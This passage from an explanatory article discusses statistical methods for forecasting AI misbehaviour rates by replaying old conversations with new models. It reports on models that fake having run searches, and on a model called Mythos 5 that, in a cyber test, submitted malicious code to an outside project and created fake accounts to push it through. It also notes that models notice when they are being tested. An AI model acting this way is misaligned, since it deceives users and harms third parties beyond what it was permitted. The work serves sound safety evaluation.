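This adjustment, known as Jeffreys smoothing, turns zero cases in 200,000 replies into an estimated rate of 0.25 per 100,000. The error bars in their charts use the formula for independent outcomes. A clustered standard error is safer if several replies come from one conversation or one user.

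### The 92% and the 54%

A developer may first want to know whether a problem will become more or less common. The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test set of real prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. The comparison covered nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, or 27 pairs of category and release.

| Change in the real rate | Pairs | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
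|---|---|---|---|
| By a factor of at least 1.5 | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

The simulation's advantage comes entirely from the large changes, and a developer doesn't know beforehand which changes will be large. In those 13 pairs, the simulation was right and the prompts wrong five times, and the reverse never happened. If the methods were equally good and the pairs independent, a split this one-sided would occur about 6% of the time.

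But the pairs are not independent. All five cases come from two categories, extremism and violent wrongdoing. No model gave an unsafe reply to the extremism prompts, so the test set predicted no change at every release and was wrong three times. All three errors come from the same weakness in the prompts.

The forecasts of the rates themselves were also informative, with a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the predicted and real rates across 60 pairs of category and release. Much of this correlation reflects stable differences between categories. For example, GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in 322 of 100,000 replies but produced extremist content in fewer than five. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

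Williams and colleagues preregistered a test of the simulation against that simple forecast. They fixed the final predictions after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the real rates. The simulation was better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Compared with rates estimated from the Challenging Prompts, it was better in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers corrected an error in that comparison after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat it as confirmation.

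### Old prefixes or a faulty environment

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers also replayed it on its own conversations to find out how much the old model's prefixes contributed to such errors. Any gap between that replay and real use must come from the replay environment, such as different software or tools. The gap between GPT-5.4's results on its own prefixes and on GPT-5.2's measures the bias in the worked example above.

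The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, close to the factor of 2.3 (6.7/2.9) in the example. The researchers suspect the main fault was a mismatch between the sampling software and the version real users had, and they have since corrected it.

This is encouraging for chats between successive models of one family, but an agent may take hundreds of steps before the point of interest, which gives two models far more opportunity to diverge. Agents also need working tools, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another model write the tools' responses for about 120,000 internal coding sessions.

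When the simulator had no extra information, a model shown a real and a simulated session side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original session, the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. But newer models may be better at noticing mistakes. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that inconsistent tool responses can still reveal that an environment is artificial and change how the model behaves.

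In ordinary chats, replayed conversations look much less like tests than traditional evaluations do. A detector model classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of runs from each group of traditional tests.

The paper names other limits. The graders may miss deception if the model's written reasoning doesn't reveal it. Users may change what they ask, for instance when a new model can do something the old one couldn't. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The researchers suggest oversampling risky prefixes and weighting the results to correct for it, but they have not yet tested this.

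### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators have no access to private ChatGPT conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat users got free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to the release of their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 of these conversations and regenerated the last reply with each of five OpenAI models. They then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies with the real-world rates.

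The forecasts were rough but useful. Their correlation with the real rates was 0.65, and 95% of them were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. With a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000, the real rate could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 110. When the researchers ranked the five models within each category, the average rank correlation with the real order was 0.57, so the data also give some indication of which model is worse.

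In the three-model comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time.

The forecasts were worst for behaviour involving tools and long tasks, with errors in six such categories about 37 times as large as in the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting, so the sample contained few situations in which an agent might claim to have finished work it never did. Sheahan and Carroll also repeated the grading without the models' reasoning, which outsiders usually cannot see. The average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

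### Importance weights

In principle, an evaluator can remove the bias from old prefixes with importance weights, like those for DIVERT's customer messages. In the two-state example, conversations in the risky state should count 0.3/0.1 = 3 times, and the others 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 times. The weighted rate is

$$0.1 \times 3 \times 0.20 + 0.9 \times 0.78 \times 0.01 = 0.067$$

which is correct. By Kish's formula, the ESS is still 69% of the number of conversations.

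Real conversations do not come sorted into two states, so the evaluator has to use the probability of the recorded text. If the old model wrote replies a₁ to a_T, and h_t is everything before reply t, the weight is

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

where π is the probability that a model writes that reply. The user's messages cancel out, provided that users respond in the same way to the same text whichever model wrote it. The weighted average is then unbiased if the old model had some chance of writing everything that the new one might. The evaluator also needs both models' probabilities. If a model reasons before it answers and the record contains only the answer, its probability is a sum over every possible line of reasoning, which is rarely practical to compute.

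To see how quickly the weights become unequal in long transcripts, suppose each step adds an independent amount with variance 0.1 to the logarithm of the weight. After T steps the variance is 0.1T, and if the logarithm is roughly normal, the ESS as a share of the number of transcripts is

$$\frac{\mathrm{ESS}}{n} = \frac{(E[w])^2}{E[w^2]} = e^{-0.1T}$$

| Steps by the old model | ESS as a share | ESS of 10,000 transcripts |
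|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 3,679 |
| 20 | 14% | 1,353 |
| 50 | 0.7% | 67 |
| 100 | 0.005% | 0.5 |

A variance of 0.1 means the two models' probabilities for a whole message typically differ by a factor of only about 1.4. For messages of several hundred tokens, the probabilities will often differ by much more, so the table is optimistic.

After 50 steps, half of the total weight belongs to 1.3% of the transcripts. A sample of 100 transcripts has a 28% chance of containing none of these. Kish's formula, calculated from the weights in such a sample, would give a misleadingly high ESS because the largest weights are missing.

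### Three ways to limit the weights

The simplest remedy is to truncate the weights, replacing every weight above a chosen limit with that limit. With 50 steps and a limit of 10, this raises the ESS from 0.7% to about 13% of the transcripts. But it also removes 38% of the total weight from the conversations most typical of the new model. In the two-state example, a limit of 2 lowers the estimate from 6.7% to 4.7%. Dividing by the sum of the truncated weights would raise it to 5.2%, still well below the true rate.

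A doubly robust estimate adds a prediction of the outcome and uses the weights only to correct the prediction's mistakes. In the example, let a be the early reply that contains the offer or doesn't, and let q̂(a) be the predicted rate of misbehaviour after it. If yᵢ is 1 when the new model misbehaves in replay i and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a)\,\hat q(a) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\,\bigl(y_i-\hat q(a_i)\bigr)$$

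The evaluator can find π_new(a) by letting the new model write that early reply many times. Suppose she predicts a 15% misbehaviour rate after an offer, when the true rate is 20%, and correctly predicts 1% otherwise. The first term is 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.052. With correct weights, the second term adds 0.1 × 3 × 0.05 = 0.015, which brings the estimate to 0.067.

| Weight after an offer | Weights alone | Doubly robust, prediction of 20% | Doubly robust, prediction of 15% |
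|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 (truncated) | 4.7% | 6.7% | 6.2% |

The estimate is right on average if either the weights or the predictions are right. If both are wrong, it is biased, though here less than with truncated weights alone. For a long transcript, the method needs a prediction at every step, and the correction still contains the product of all the ratios. With an ESS of 0.7%, the noise is small only if the predictions are very good.

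She can also weight fewer steps of the transcript. Weighting only the last ten gives an ESS of 37%, but it assumes that the earlier steps either don't affect misbehaviour or are equally likely under both models. If the offer came before those ten steps, the weights would not account for it and the estimate would stay near 2.9%.

Another way is to cut the recording after ten steps and let the new model write the rest. This requires a simulated user, or simulated tools for an agent, and unrealistic simulated responses add a new bias. For ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in preliminary trials with several simulated turns, which fits their finding that old prefixes caused only moderate errors. If an agent's environment can be reset, the new model can run from step zero, which requires no old text or weights.

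### Repeating the Mythos 5 incident

A replay can also start from a single unusual transcript. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs of AISI's July test (21%, with a Wilson interval from 11% to 35%). Because these were complete runs, the figure estimates a rate for that test, in which the model had internet access and no cyber safeguards. In the most severe run, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press for its approval.

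AISI repeated that run from edited summaries rather than the full transcript. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) cut the transcript off just before the model submitted the code and summarised it with the process used in the original test. They then removed wording that described real people as simulated and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the project's maintainer was a real person. Each model received a version of this summary and had 50 turns to continue, while another model simulated the tools' responses. The history, environment and budget all differed from those of the original run, so the results describe a reconstructed situation.

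The researchers ran each model 225 times, with 25 runs at each of nine clarification counts. With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs, so its probability of continuing in that situation is above 0.89 with 95% confidence. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs, or 12%, with an interval from 4% to 30%.

Anthropic continued from a point in the transcript, and the 83% that Kumari reports for those replays is good evidence that the recorded attack was a typical result of the situation. Replays can also suggest that a recorded result was atypical. In a separate set of incidents, Anthropic examined a research model that had stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. When researchers reran it from points in the transcript, it usually went on attacking, so the original ending may have been lucky.

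How much this adds to the overall rate depends on how often fresh runs reach the same point. If 2% of them did, a prefix value of 0.83 would add 1.7 percentage points, and if 20% did, it would add 16.6 points. Choosing a transcript that contains an attack also makes a high prefix value more likely. All replays of that transcript form one cluster.

When another model is given the record, it starts partway through an attack that Mythos 5 planned. In AISI's replays, GPT-5.5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 all often continued the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated scenarios, in which a model starts from a summary of failed attempts at a security challenge and has to decide for itself whether to attack an outsider. In these scenarios, the same three models tried to deliver malicious code in 0%, 1% and 0.3% of runs, respectively.

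Part of this contrast comes from the definitions, because the replays also counted preparations as continuing the attack. The newer Anthropic models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, which may have lowered their rates in the scenarios. But one would also expect this contrast if these models seldom start such an attack and often continue one already under way. In that case, the old prefixes would make the new models look worse than they are, the reverse of the worked example.

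Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of 500 runs, five in each of 100 scenarios. The standard error is between 2.2 percentage points (if runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different ones) and 4.9 points (if they always have the same outcome). These runs are much better evidence of a general tendency than any number of replays of one transcript, because they cover many situations. But AISI wrote the scenarios to resemble the incident, so the 60% rate applies to security challenges in which the permitted approaches have already failed, not to the model's ordinary work.
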